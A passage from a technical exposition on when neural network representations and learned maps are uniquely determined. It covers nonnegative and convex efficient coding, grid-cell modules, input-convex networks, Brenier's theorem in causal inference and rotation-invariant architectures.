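If every combination of values occurs, the sources fill a square and the mixed code needs two offsets of √2. Their squares add up to 4, so the separate code is better. If only combinations with |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1 occur, the sources fill a diamond and the mixed code needs two offsets of 0.71. Their squares add up to 1, so the mixed code is better. If we gradually cut the corners off the square, the two codes become equally good when the cuts reach the circle of radius 1.

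The general theorem replaces the circle with an ellipse. Suppose each source has had its mean subtracted and, if necessary, its sign flipped so that its smallest value is no further from zero than its largest. Let F be the matrix whose diagonal entries are the squares of these smallest values and whose off-diagonal entries are the negated covariances. The best code separates the sources if and only if the convex hull of the sources' values contains the ellipse xᵀF⁻¹x = 1. This condition does not depend on the weight penalty λ.

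The best code can use separate neurons for the sources even when they are strongly correlated. Suppose each of two sources is either −1 or 1, they agree 99 per cent of the time, and each kind of disagreement occurs half a per cent of the time. The ellipse is then long and thin and reaches almost to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All four corners occur, so the convex hull is the full square. The square contains the ellipse, so the best code uses separate neurons. If we remove either of the rare corners, the best code mixes the sources.

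This extreme sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues also show that a network ignores very rare combinations when it can give up some accuracy to use less energy.

In simulations of the linear network, deleting a single data point was enough to change the best code from separate to mixed. Further simulations tested nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One ReLU network was given an image with a single bright pixel and had two outputs: which of nine regions the pixel was in, and which of nine places it occupied within that region. Removing corner combinations of the two answers from the training data made neurons mix them, but removing the diagonal combinations did not. Adding correlations without removing any combinations caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both changes made the answers equally statistically dependent.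 A nonlinear autoencoder and a method for disentangling images showed the same pattern.

### When the input already mixes the sources

Networks seldom receive the sources directly. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues assume that the input is x = As, where s is the vector of sources and each column of the matrix A gives one source's effect on the input. An autoencoder with nonnegative activities must reconstruct x exactly while minimising its objective. Recovering both A and s is a form of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, in which only one of the two factors has to be nonnegative.

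The answer is again an ellipse, but its matrix now depends on A:

F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the sources, and D is the positive diagonal matrix that makes each diagonal entry of F equal to the square of the corresponding source's smallest value. Each neuron in the best code follows at most one source, and every source has a neuron, if and only if two conditions hold. The convex hull of the sources must contain the ellipse, and it may touch the ellipse only where the tangent is perpendicular to a source axis. According to Dorrell and colleagues, this is the first necessary and sufficient condition for semi-nonnegative factorisation.

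The proof starts from the best separate code and adds a neuron with small weights w. To leading order, this changes the cost by the square of the smallest value of w·s, minus wᵀFw. Some choice of w lowers the cost exactly when the hull does not contain the ellipse. Because the problem is convex in Q, a code that no small change can improve is optimal. The condition on touching rules out mixed codes with the same cost. A neuron's activity may still either rise or fall with its source if the source's range is symmetric about its mean.

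When the columns of A are orthogonal and have length 1, F reduces to the earlier matrix and λ has no effect. Otherwise A warps the ellipse. Let two independent sources be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the columns of A have length 1 and dot product c. The diagonal entries of F are then 1, and the other entries are

f = 2c + 2λc/(1 − c²).

The hull is the full square, which contains the ellipse when f is between −1 and 1. With c = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, f is about 0.55 and the best code separates the sources. With c = 0.5, f exceeds 1 for every positive λ, and the best code mixes the sources, even though they are independent and every combination occurs. The input now varies mostly with s₁ + s₂, so a neuron that encodes the sum reduces the penalty on readout weights by more than it increases the penalty on activity. A wide range of combinations therefore guarantees separate neurons only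 if the input doesn't align the sources too much.

Alignment can also help the network separate the sources. Positively correlated sources stretch the ellipse towards (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whereas a positive c stretches it towards (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the two effects can cancel. Dorrell and colleagues found in simulations that, for one dataset, the network separated the sources when A was orthogonal but not when its columns pointed partly in opposite directions. For another dataset, it separated them only when the columns were partly aligned. They also extended the theorem to networks that may make reconstruction errors, where the same data could produce neurons that each encode one source under weak penalties and neurons that mix sources under strong penalties.

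### Unique neurons without known sources

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its activity depends on something in the world, such as the animal's position. If rotations could scramble the tuning curves without affecting performance, the curves would reveal little about what the brain computes. Dorrell and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition under which no rotation can do this. The condition involves only the activities, so applying it doesn't require knowing the sources.

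Many ellipsoids, with different tilts, are centred on the neurons' mean activities and just touch every wall of the nonnegative region. If the convex hull of the activity vectors contains at least one of these ellipsoids, and again touches it only in the permitted places, then every rotation that keeps the activities nonnegative only reorders the neurons. The proof follows the argument for the round cone.

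The paper illustrates this with two neurons that each respond to a range of positions along a line. When the ranges were far enough apart, the activities satisfied the condition. When the ranges overlapped more, the condition failed, and a rotation produced two different nonnegative tuning curves with the same Q.

Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that the condition is also necessary. The activities (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. Swapping the two neurons is the only rotation that keeps these activities nonnegative, but their convex hull is a line segment, which can't contain an ellipse. Allowing flat ellipses would fix this case but not all others. Showing one input more often moves the mean, and with it the ellipses, but doesn't change which rotations keep the activities nonnegative.

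The theorem also doesn't cover networks with silent neurons. If one neuron has activity 1 and another is always at 0, a rotation can change their activities to 0.8 and 0.6, giving both neurons the same tuning curve at different strengths. A network with spare neurons may therefore contain scaled copies of a tuning curve, though these copies don't mix different tuning curves.

Sometimes several neurons together encode one variable, such as a direction, and a rotation can mix their activities. Dorrell and colleagues show that an optimal code still represents two such variables in separate groups of neurons if the variables can take every combination of values. This result assumes that the cost is strictly convex in the similarities of the activities after subtracting their means.

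### Grid cells and rewards

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in the same module have copies of one lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing differs between modules. A neuron could in principle mix the lattices of two modules.

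Whether mixing saves energy depends on how the lattices' spatial frequencies are related. The 2024 paper explains this with simple waves. If one signal is cos t and the other is cos 2t, they are never both −1, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. Their joint range is therefore missing a corner, which lets neurons that mix the signals use smaller offsets. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the signals come arbitrarily close to every combination of values and should have separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues prove both results for linear recurrent networks, which feed their activities back into themselves at each time step. For ratios such as 3 to 2, they prove separation only in limited settings, but simulations support it more generally.

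*Convex Efficient Coding* applies the second theorem to pairs of model grid cells from different modules. The pairs satisfied the theorem's condition unless one module's frequency was close to an integer multiple of the other's. In those cases, Dorrell and colleagues found a rotation that mixed the cells and kept every activity nonnegative. They conclude that real grid cells form separate modules because the modules' frequencies are not integer multiples of one another. Other theories predict non-integer frequency ratios on the grounds that they encode position efficiently. The calculation used idealised cells, so it explains the modules only if the brain minimises a similar objective.

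Range may also explain why two experiments seem to conflict. Butler and colleagues found in 2019 that rewards rotated the grid patterns of rats' cells, but the cells still encoded only position. In the same year, Boccara and colleagues found that the patterns warped towards the rewards, so the cells encoded both position and reward. Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day, which ruled out some combinations of position and reward. Butler's team alternated fixed sites with random ones, so every combination could occur, though some were much more common. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the contrast in a recurrent network that moved through simulated rooms. The best code kept position and reward separate when some rooms had random rewards, but mixed them when every room had fixed ones.

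Their simulations also suggest that some reports of mixed neurons may be mistaken. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects, and each neuron encoded only one of them. The objects' positions were correlated, though any combination was possible. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third responded to both of the others.

### Near misses, other costs and checking

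The proofs assume that the network has reached the exact optimum, and the theorem about tuning curves also assumes that the optimal Q is unique. Small departures from the scattering condition are sometimes harmless. For example, the activities (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) allow turns of only about 0.6 degrees. But even activities that satisfy the condition can be nearly ambiguous. For (2.01, 1, 0) and its reorderings, a half turn about (1, 1, 1) swaps each neuron's high and low activities while producing none below −0.0033. With measurement noise larger than that, we couldn't tell which set of neurons was right. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) handles noisy data by requiring the activities to fill a somewhat wider cone than C. It notes that, for more than two neurons, satisfying the original condition already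 means filling some wider cone, but the margin may be tiny.

The ellipses also depend on the measure of activity. The 2024 paper shows that sources with a full range of combinations still separate under several other measures, but its exact threshold holds only for squared activity. The paper leaves out noise, anatomical limits on connections, and any further computation the neurons may have to perform.

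For nonnegativity to fix individual neurons, units must also reach zero. Tanh units can be negative, so this argument doesn't restrict their rotations. Sigmoidal units with values between 0 and 1 are always positive, so on any finite set of inputs, a small enough rotation keeps their activities positive. For ReLU units, the argument is conservative, because it doesn't rule out rotations that keep activities nonnegative but produce activities that no ReLU layer could compute from the same inputs.

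Finally, one usually can't check the conditions directly for the sources of a real dataset, because the sources are unknown. For measured activities, one can check the scattering condition with the method in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024). It looks for the longest vector whose entries add up to 1 and whose dot product with every activity vector is nonnegative. The condition holds if the greatest length is 1 and only the axis vectors have that length. If the activity vectors are (1, 1, 0) and its reorderings, the vector (1, 1, −1) meets both requirements and has length 1.73, so the condition fails.

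This search maximises a convex function and is NP-hard in general. With commercial optimisation software, Gillis and Luce could check random examples with up to 10 neurons and 100 inputs in a few seconds on average, and they report success with up to a few dozen neurons and a few thousand inputs. Many artificial networks have far wider layers. A quicker test can at least show that the condition fails. The condition requires each of r neurons to be silent on at least r − 1 inputs, so in a layer of 1,000 units it fails if any unit is silent on fewer than 999 of the recorded inputs.

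## Learned functions that must be convex in their input

Nonnegative weights, if placed correctly, make a network's output convex in its input. This restricts the function the network can compute, whereas nonnegative activities restrict its representation. The gradient of a convex function maps inputs to vectors, and two probability distributions are enough to determine this map, even though convexity does not make the weights unique.

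### Networks with a convex output

Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced input-convex networks in 2017. They wanted networks whose output one could reliably minimise over the input, which is easier when every local minimum is global. Engineers now also use such networks to model how materials store energy. Each layer computes

zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + Vₖx + bₖ),

where zₖ contains the previous layer's activities and x is the original input, which every layer receives again. The weights W, which connect one hidden layer to the next or to the output, must be nonnegative. The weights V on the original input can have any sign, and so can the biases. The activation σ must be convex and must never decrease, a condition that ReLU satisfies.

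Convexity then passes from layer to layer. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and it remains convex when the affine term Vₖx + bₖ is added. Applying a convex function that never decreases also preserves convexity. If σ can decrease, convexity can be lost. For example, x² − 1 is convex, but its square (x² − 1)² is not, because it equals 0 at −1 and 1 and rises to 1 between them.

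These networks can approximate any continuous convex function on a bounded closed convex region. The maximum of finitely many affine functions comes as close to such a function as desired, and an input-convex network can compute this maximum exactly. For three affine functions,

max(l₁, l₂, l₃) = l₃ + ReLU(ReLU(l₁ − l₂) + l₂ − l₃).

The only weight between hidden units here is 1, and the remaining terms are affine functions of x.

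Of the two five-unit networks that approximate x² between 0 and 1, network A is input-convex, since its readout weights are all 0.2 or 0.4. Network B has a readout weight of −1.75, and its output is convex on the interval but stops rising at x = 1, so it isn't convex on the whole line. The rule excludes B, but it still allows many ways to compute the same function. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x, and both formulas obey the rule.

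### Brenier's theorem

Let P and Q be probability distributions over vectors of the same dimension, and let P have a density. Many maps T may turn P into Q, meaning that T(z) has distribution Q when z has distribution P. Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that exactly one of these maps is the gradient ∇φ of a convex function φ, ignoring differences on sets of probability zero. The gradient is the vector of φ's slopes in each coordinate direction. Brenier assumed finite variances, in which case this map also minimises the average squared distance between z and T(z). Robert McCann removed the assumption in 1995.

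In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function never decreases. Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *Statistical Convergence Rates of Optimal Transport Map Estimation between General Distributions*, give the example of the maps x + 1 and −x + 1, which both turn a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 into one with mean 1. Only x + 1 is increasing. The increasing map between two distributions always sends the median to the median and the 90th percentile to the 90th.

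In higher dimensions, raising one input of a convex function can lower other components of its gradient. In *Brenier Isotonic Regression*, Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026) give the example of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Softmax is the gradient of the convex function log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_d)), yet raising one score lowers the probabilities of the other classes.

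The gradient of a convex function cannot be a rotation other than the identity, because the derivative matrix of a gradient is symmetric and convexity prevents it from having negative eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue of a symmetric rotation matrix is 1 or −1, so one without negative eigenvalues must be the identity.

A weaker notion of monotonicity would not be enough. A map T is monotone in the ordinary sense if

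(T(u) − T(v))·(u − v) ≥ 0 for every u and v.

A 45-degree turn meets this condition because it rotates the difference between any two points by less than 90 degrees. The gradient of a convex function is also cyclically monotone, which means that no finite group of points could reduce the total squared distance travelled by exchanging destinations. A 45-degree turn is not cyclically monotone, since it moves each of eight points equally spaced on a circle to its neighbour's place, when the points could fill the same eight places without moving. Gunsilius (2025), in *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data*, attributes the uniqueness of Brenier's map to this stronger condition.

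### One covariance matrix, many mechanisms

Suppose two observed variables are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ = [2, 1; 1, 2]. The model x = Az, with standard Gaussian latents z, fits them whenever AAᵀ = Σ. Infinitely many matrices A satisfy this condition because rotating z doesn't change its distribution.

| Matrix A | Gradient of a convex function? | Latents inferred from x = (1.41, 0.71) |
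|---|---|---|
| [1.37, 0.37; 0.37, 1.37] | Yes | (0.97, 0.26) |
| [−1.37, −0.37; −0.37, −1.37] | No, because its eigenvalues are negative | (−0.97, −0.26) |
| [1.41, 0; 0.71, 1.22] | No, because it isn't symmetric | (1, 0) |
| [1.22, 0.71; 0, 1.41] | No, because it isn't symmetric | (0.87, 0.5) |

The map Az is the gradient of a convex function only if A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Only the matrix in the top row meets both requirements and gives the right covariance.

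The matrix in the third row is the Cholesky factor of Σ. In that model, z₁ affects both observed variables and z₂ affects only the second. If the data arose this way, the convexity requirement gives a unique but wrong answer. The inferred latents are the true ones rotated by 15 degrees, so an observation produced by z₁ alone seems to involve both latents. The angle is 15 degrees because the observed variables have a correlation of 0.5, and it would approach 45 degrees as the correlation approached 1.

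More data on x can't show that the convexity assumption is wrong, because Brenier's theorem guarantees that, for any latent distribution with a density and any data distribution of the same dimension, the gradient of some convex function maps the first exactly onto the second. The assumption only selects one mechanism from those that fit the distribution of x.

The choice also depends on the units of measurement. If we measure x₁ in a unit half as large, its values double, the covariance matrix becomes [8, 2; 2, 2], and the inferred latents turn by about 5 degrees. Triangular matrices such as the Cholesky factor don't have this problem, but they depend on the order of the variables, as the last two rows of the table show.

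### Keeping latents informative

In variational autoencoders, the posterior (the distribution of the latents given an observation) sometimes equals the prior for every observation, so the latents carry no information about the data. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that this collapse happens exactly when the probability of the data, p(x|z), is the same for every value of z. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(z)·p(x|z), so it equals the prior only if p(x|z) doesn't vary with z.

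They call a latent identifiable if p(x|z) varies with z. This requirement is weak because it concerns a single fitted model and does not require different models to agree about the latents.

Their example is a model that picks one of two clusters at random, draws a vector from that cluster's Gaussian, and passes it through a flexible network. They consider fitting it to 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. One solution recovers the two clusters. In another, both of the model's clusters are the same Gaussian, and the network turns that Gaussian into the whole dataset. The cluster label then has no effect on the data, and its posterior is 50–50 for every point. Both solutions reach the highest possible likelihood, so the collapse doesn't come from poor optimisation.

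Wang and colleagues prevent exact collapse by making the decoder one-to-one. The gradient of a strictly convex function never takes the same value twice, because (∇φ(u) − ∇φ(v))·(u − v) is positive whenever u and v differ. The decoder computes such gradients with input-convex networks and combines them with matrices that map small vectors one-to-one into a larger space. Different latent values then give different distributions of x, whatever the weights. Other remedies change the training objective, so the model may no longer have the highest likelihood. In their tests on synthetic and real data, Wang and colleagues' models collapsed less than existing methods and fit the data no worse.

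The guarantee doesn't depend on choosing the right prior, but it doesn't establish that the latents are the true causes. It also allows near-collapse. For example, if x = 0.001z plus noise of variance 1, the decoder is one-to-one, but observing x reduces the variance of a standard Gaussian z by only about one part in a million.

### Convex potential flows

Convex potential flows, which Chin-Wei Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, generate data as x = ∇φ(z), where z is usually Gaussian and φ is a strictly convex input-convex network with a smooth activation. ReLU alone would not work, because ∇φ would be constant on each linear piece. To recover z from x, one minimises φ(z) − x·z, a convex function of z whose gradient is zero exactly when ∇φ(z) = x.

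A single map of this kind can approximate any data distribution with a density, and it approaches Brenier's map as the fit improves. The latent distribution must be fixed in advance, since a different one would give a different map.

Stacking several such maps makes a flow more flexible but loses the uniqueness, because a composition of gradients of convex functions need not be the gradient of a convex function. For example, [2, 1; 1, 2] and [1, 0; 0, 4] are both symmetric with positive eigenvalues, but their product, [2, 4; 1, 8], isn't symmetric. A long enough stack can even reproduce rotations.

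### Unobserved causes in economics

Economists often want to know how a treatment X affects an outcome Y when people differ in unobserved ways. They write Y = g(X, U), where U stands for those differences. Gunsilius's 2025 review gives the example of school grades X, later earnings Y and an ability index U. Suppose ability is independent of grades and, at any given grade, more able people earn more. Someone at the 80th percentile of earnings for their grade is then at the 80th percentile of ability. The data therefore determine g up to the choice of scale for ability.

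Gunsilius (2018), in *Point-identification in multivariate nonseparable triangular models*, extends this reasoning to several unobserved causes by letting g be the gradient of a convex function of U. The theorem also allows the treatment to depend on the unobserved causes, as when people with particular tastes choose particular products. It needs an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. Two separate markets can serve as the two values of an instrument. The theorem's other main assumptions are:

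- There are as many unobserved causes as outcomes, and as many unobserved influences on the treatment as treatment variables.
- The distribution of the unobserved causes of the outcome is known.
- At one known value of the instrument, the treatment equals the unobserved influences on it, which fixes their distribution.
- The distributions of the treatment at different values of the instrument cross in a suitable way. This excludes some simple cases in which the instrument only shifts the treatment by a constant.

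Under these conditions the data determine the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't supply a method for calculating it.

In the 2025 review, Gunsilius is more sceptical about using the theorem this way, calling it artificial in most applications to assume that there are exactly as many unobserved causes as outcomes. A single index or an unlimited number of causes would be easier to justify. Even in one dimension, monotonicity implies that a person at the 10th percentile of the unobserved index can never change rank. Other assumptions also select exactly one map, so uniqueness alone doesn't justify assuming monotonicity. For example, minimising a cost that grows more and more slowly with distance can select a unique map that isn't monotone. Such a map might suit cases where very high and very low values of U have similar bad effects. Gunsilius suggests varying the cost to see how much the conclusions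 change.

### Which restaurants changed, and how

*An Optimal Transport Approach to Causal Inference* (Torous, Gunsilius and Rigollet, 2021) applies Brenier's map to a famous dataset on the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. The paper uses the map to estimate how the joint distribution of full-time and part-time jobs changed in 76 Pennsylvania fast-food restaurants, then applies the same map to 315 restaurants in New Jersey to estimate what would have happened there without the increase.

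| Method | Effect on full-time jobs per restaurant | Effect on part-time jobs per restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average changes | +3.45 | −1.00 |
| Monotone map for each kind of job separately | +2.61 | −1.52 |
| Brenier's map for both together | +3.07 | −1.79 |

This method requires that the latent distribution within each state stay the same over time, and that the same latent characteristics lead to the same outcomes in both states when the wage doesn't change. The distribution itself can be unknown. In a simulation where the true change was the gradient of a convex function, the method's average error in the estimated distribution was 0.008, compared with 0.089 for separate monotone maps. The simulation doesn't test what happens when the true change is some other map.

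Torous and colleagues consider ordinary monotonicity easy to interpret, since it means roughly that outcomes before and after don't move in opposite directions, but they call the cyclic version obscure. Instead of assuming cyclic monotonicity directly, they assume that the later outcomes take only finitely many values. By a theorem of Saks and Yu, ordinary monotonicity then implies cyclic monotonicity. The extra assumption excludes rotations just as the cyclic condition does, although they describe it as essentially vacuous because the number of values can be arbitrarily large. For example, a 45-degree rotation is monotone, but rounding its outputs to a fine enough grid always breaks monotonicity somewhere.

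They are more doubtful that the treatment itself preserves ranks, an assumption needed to match each treated restaurant with its own counterfactual outcome. A policy that affects small restaurants much more than large ones could change their order. If each unit's latent characteristics stay constant, following the same units over time makes monotonicity testable, and Torous and colleagues remark that in practice a monotone function seldom fits such paired data exactly.

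### Counterfactuals for individuals

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to a particular individual if something had been different. To answer it, we infer the individual's latent u from the observed outcome x, change the cause, and recompute the outcome with the same u. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, use a small example to show why the data may not determine the answer. The cause is 0 or 1, and u is uniform between 0 and 1. One mechanism gives u when the cause is 0 and 1 + u when it is 1. Another gives u when the cause is 0 and 2 − u when it is 1. Both produce the same data, but for someone with outcome 0.8 under cause 0, the first predicts 1.8 under cause 1 and the second predicts 1.2. Requiring the individual to keep the same rank selects 1.8.

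For outcomes with several coordinates, such as images, they replace this requirement with Brenier's map from the latents to the outcomes, using a separate map for each value of the cause. They approximate each map with a flow, a learned velocity field that carries each latent vector to an outcome with as little kinetic energy as possible. The theorem assumes that the latent vector is independent of the cause, has as many coordinates as the outcome, and is uniformly distributed on a cube. It also assumes that the outcomes have well-behaved densities on bounded convex regions.

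De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues defend rank preservation as consistent and fair because it stops an intervention from reversing the order of individuals. They prefer Brenier's map to triangular maps because it doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. They acknowledge that whether rank preservation is appropriate depends on the application.

Their choice of a uniform latent distribution can change the counterfactuals, though they fix it "without loss of generality" on the grounds that an invertible map connects any two latent distributions. Counterfactuals agree only if the same connecting map works for every value of the cause, which Brenier's maps don't guarantee. For example, suppose the outcome is standard Gaussian under cause 0 and Gaussian with the covariance matrix [2, 1; 1, 2] under cause 1. With standard Gaussian latents, an individual at (1, 0) under cause 0 has the counterfactual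 (1.37, 0.37) under cause 1. If the first latent has variance 4 instead of 1, the counterfactual is (1.39, 0.49), even though both models fit the data exactly.

Rank preservation also doesn't guarantee ordinary monotonicity. The counterfactual map undoes one Brenier map and applies another, so it needn't be the gradient of a convex function. Undoing the first map might multiply the outcome by [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1], and applying the second might multiply the result by [10, 0; 0, 1]. Two individuals who differed by (−0.5, 1) would then differ by (4, 0.55), which violates ordinary monotonicity. The proof by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring angles in a way that varies from point to point. They note that ordinary monotonicity needs a further condition, such as the two multiplications giving the same result in either order.

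They tested the method on points on ellipses, where the true counterfactuals are known. The latents determine an ellipse's dimensions, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the position of the point at that angle. The average errors were:

| Method | Error in counterfactual positions |
|---|---|
| Earlier model by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues | 607% |
| Flow with transport computed across all angles together | 47% |
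| Flow without optimal transport | 2.30% |
| Flow with transport computed separately for each angle | 0.76% |

Computing the transport across all angles together makes the latents depend on the angle, which violates the independence assumption. The low error of the ordinary flow suggests that most of the improvement on the earlier model came from using a flow, not from optimal transport. The test also favours the convexity assumption, because at each angle the true mechanism multiplies each latent by a positive number, and such a map is the gradient of a convex function.

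The true counterfactuals for chest X-rays are unknown, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether a separate classifier recognised the attribute they had changed. Adding optimal transport to the flow raised the classifier's score for race from 93.1 to 95.3 per cent, but lowered it for disease from 93.0 to 92.1 per cent. They suggest that the disease score may have fallen because unobserved factors link disease to the latents, or because batches of 64 images were too small to approximate Brenier's map well. They also warn that a good score on such checks doesn't show that the counterfactuals are correct.

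## Interpretable networks with rotational invariance and convexity built in

A designer can also require the function f to be invariant to rotations of its input, so that f(Rx) = f(x) for every rotation R. These differ from the rotations that scramble an internal representation, which act on the hidden activities. Engineers combine this requirement with convexity in models of rubber and other materials, hoping to read physical properties off the trained weights.

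### One variable in place of many

A rotationally invariant function depends only on the length of its input, because any two vectors of the same length differ by a rotation. It can be written as f(x) = g(‖x‖), where g is a function of one variable, so the number of grid cells needed to approximate it no longer grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The function f determines g, because g(r) = f(r, 0, …, 0), but many networks can compute g. Suppose f(x) = ‖x‖² for vectors of length up to 1. The five-unit networks A and B, which approximate the square of a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.02, both approximate f if they receive ‖x‖ as their input. As the length grows, the units in A still switch on, while most in B switch off.

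If the input consists of several vectors that rotate together, such as the positions of atoms around the centre of a molecule, the function depends on the angles between the vectors as well as their lengths. It can therefore be written in terms of their dot products, which form a matrix like Q, but computed from the inputs instead of the hidden activities.

### Universal approximation with a symmetry

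Yarotsky (2018), in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*, proved that networks with a built-in symmetry can approximate every continuous function that has the same symmetry. The theorem covers all finite symmetry groups and the rotations. Yarotsky gives two ways to build the networks.

One way to make a network invariant is to take an ordinary network N and average N(Rx) over every symmetry R. Suppose N is within ε of an invariant target function f on a region that contains every rotated copy of the inputs. Since f(Rx) = f(x), each N(Rx) is within ε of f(x), and so is their average. For a finite group, the average is a finite sum. For rotations, it is an integral, which one can estimate by sampling rotations.

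Another way to make a network invariant is to compute a few invariant polynomials and feed them to an ordinary network. David Hilbert proved in the 1890s that finitely many polynomials generate all the invariant ones. For example, x₁² + … + x_d² generates them for rotations of a single vector, and x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ generate them for reorderings of two numbers. Yarotsky's proof approximates f by a polynomial, averages it to make it invariant, rewrites it in terms of the generators, and then applies the ordinary universal approximation theorem.

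Neither construction determines the network's internal representations. Different networks can have the same average. If the symmetry is a change of sign, for example, x² and x² + 5x both average to x². Yarotsky notes that the generators aren't unique either. For example, x₁² + x₂² could replace x₁x₂. A network that receives x₁x₂ as an input can output it directly, but one that receives the sum of squares instead has to compute ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁² + x₂²)].

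For more complicated groups, generators are hard to find and their number grows rapidly with the dimension. Designers therefore often use simpler invariant networks, some of which are not universal. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Santin and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with one hidden layer whose output does not depend on the order of the n inputs. In the table, S is the sum of the inputs and φ is any continuous function.

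| What each hidden unit receives | Functions the networks can approximate | A function they miss |
|---|---|---|
| One input | φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ) | (x₁ + x₂)², for n = 2 |
| One input and S | φ(x₁, S) + … + φ(xₙ, S) | x₁x₂x₃x₄, for n = 4 |
| All inputs, with a copy of the unit for every ordering | Every continuous function that ignores order | None |

The last design needs 3,628,800 copies of each unit for ten inputs.

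All three designs can tell apart any two inputs that aren't reorderings of each other. For example, (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same sum, but adding up φ(x) = x² gives 2 for one and 4 for the other. Researchers have often compared designs by this ability, and Pacini and colleagues show that it doesn't determine what a design can approximate. With two inputs, every function in the top row satisfies

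f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

For (x₁ + x₂)², the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so any such network is wrong by at least ½ at one of the four points.

The design in the middle row can approximate the product of three inputs, although Pacini and colleagues say it cannot, because the product is the sum of xᵢ³/3 − S·xᵢ²/2 + S³/18 over the three inputs, where S is the sum of the inputs. The design does miss some other functions of three inputs, such as the square of the product. Their analysis covers only finite groups and shallow networks, and Segol and Lipman showed earlier that another hidden layer makes the middle design universal. For rotations of a single vector, there is no such gap, because an ordinary network that receives ‖x‖² is already universal.

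### When a rotation hides the projections

Some networks are meant to be explained through the directions they pick out in the input. They compute

f(x) = μ + h₁(w₁·x) + … + h_k(w_k·x),

where each h is a small network with one input. A reader can plot each h as a curve and look at the weights in w to see which inputs it depends on. Statisticians call this an additive index model. With enough terms it is a universal approximator, since each term is a ridge function.

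Because f is rotationally invariant, these directions are meaningless. Let f(x) = x₁² + x₂², and let u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then f also equals u₁² + u₂², and it has the same form in every other pair of perpendicular axes. Suppose x₁ is a borrower's income and x₂ the borrower's debt, both suitably scaled. From one network, a reader would infer that income and debt have separate effects, and from another network with identical predictions, that their sum and difference do.

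Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, require the directions to be perpendicular and of length 1. They compare their identifiability conditions with those that Ming Yuan proved in 2011 for directions that need not be perpendicular. Both sets of conditions assume conventions that remove shifts, rescalings and changes of sign.

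| | Yuan's conditions | Conditions with perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions h | At most one, with its direction perpendicular to all the others | At most one |
| Quadratic functions h | At most one | Any number, if the coefficients of their squares all differ |
| Directions | Linearly independent | Always satisfied |

Two linear functions cause trouble because they can share a linear term in many ways. For example, x₁ equals u₁/√2 + u₂/√2.

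The product x₁x₂ shows why perpendicular directions allow more quadratic functions. For any positive s,

x₁x₂ = ¼(s·x₁ + x₂/s)² − ¼(s·x₁ − x₂/s)².

Without further constraints, s can have any value. The two directions are perpendicular only when s = 1, which gives ½u₁² − ½u₂². In general, a sum of quadratic functions has the form xᵀUx plus linear terms, where U is a symmetric matrix. If the directions are perpendicular, they must be eigenvectors of U, and the coefficients are their eigenvalues. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are unique up to sign and length. For x₁² + x₂², U is the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector.

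The price of this uniqueness is universal approximation. A space with p inputs has room for only p perpendicular directions, so one can't keep adding terms. With two inputs, for instance, x₁²x₂² is a sum of four ridge functions:

x₁²x₂² = [(x₁ + x₂)⁴ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴ − 2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴]/12.

No sum of two functions along perpendicular directions comes arbitrarily close to it.

Yang and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off on simulated data with ten correlated inputs and noise of variance 1, so the expected squared error of any model was at least 1. In one test, the true function was the sum of a line, a parabola, an exponential curve and a sine curve along perpendicular directions. The network constrained to perpendicular directions recovered all four, while an earlier design without that constraint split the sine curve into two similar curves along correlated directions. With 10,000 examples,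 their errors were 1.004 and 1.005, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Four other tests used functions that are not sums of this form. With 10,000 examples, the constrained network was slightly more accurate on two and less accurate on the other two. The largest gap was on a sine multiplied by an exponential, where the constrained network's error was 1.027 against 1.003.

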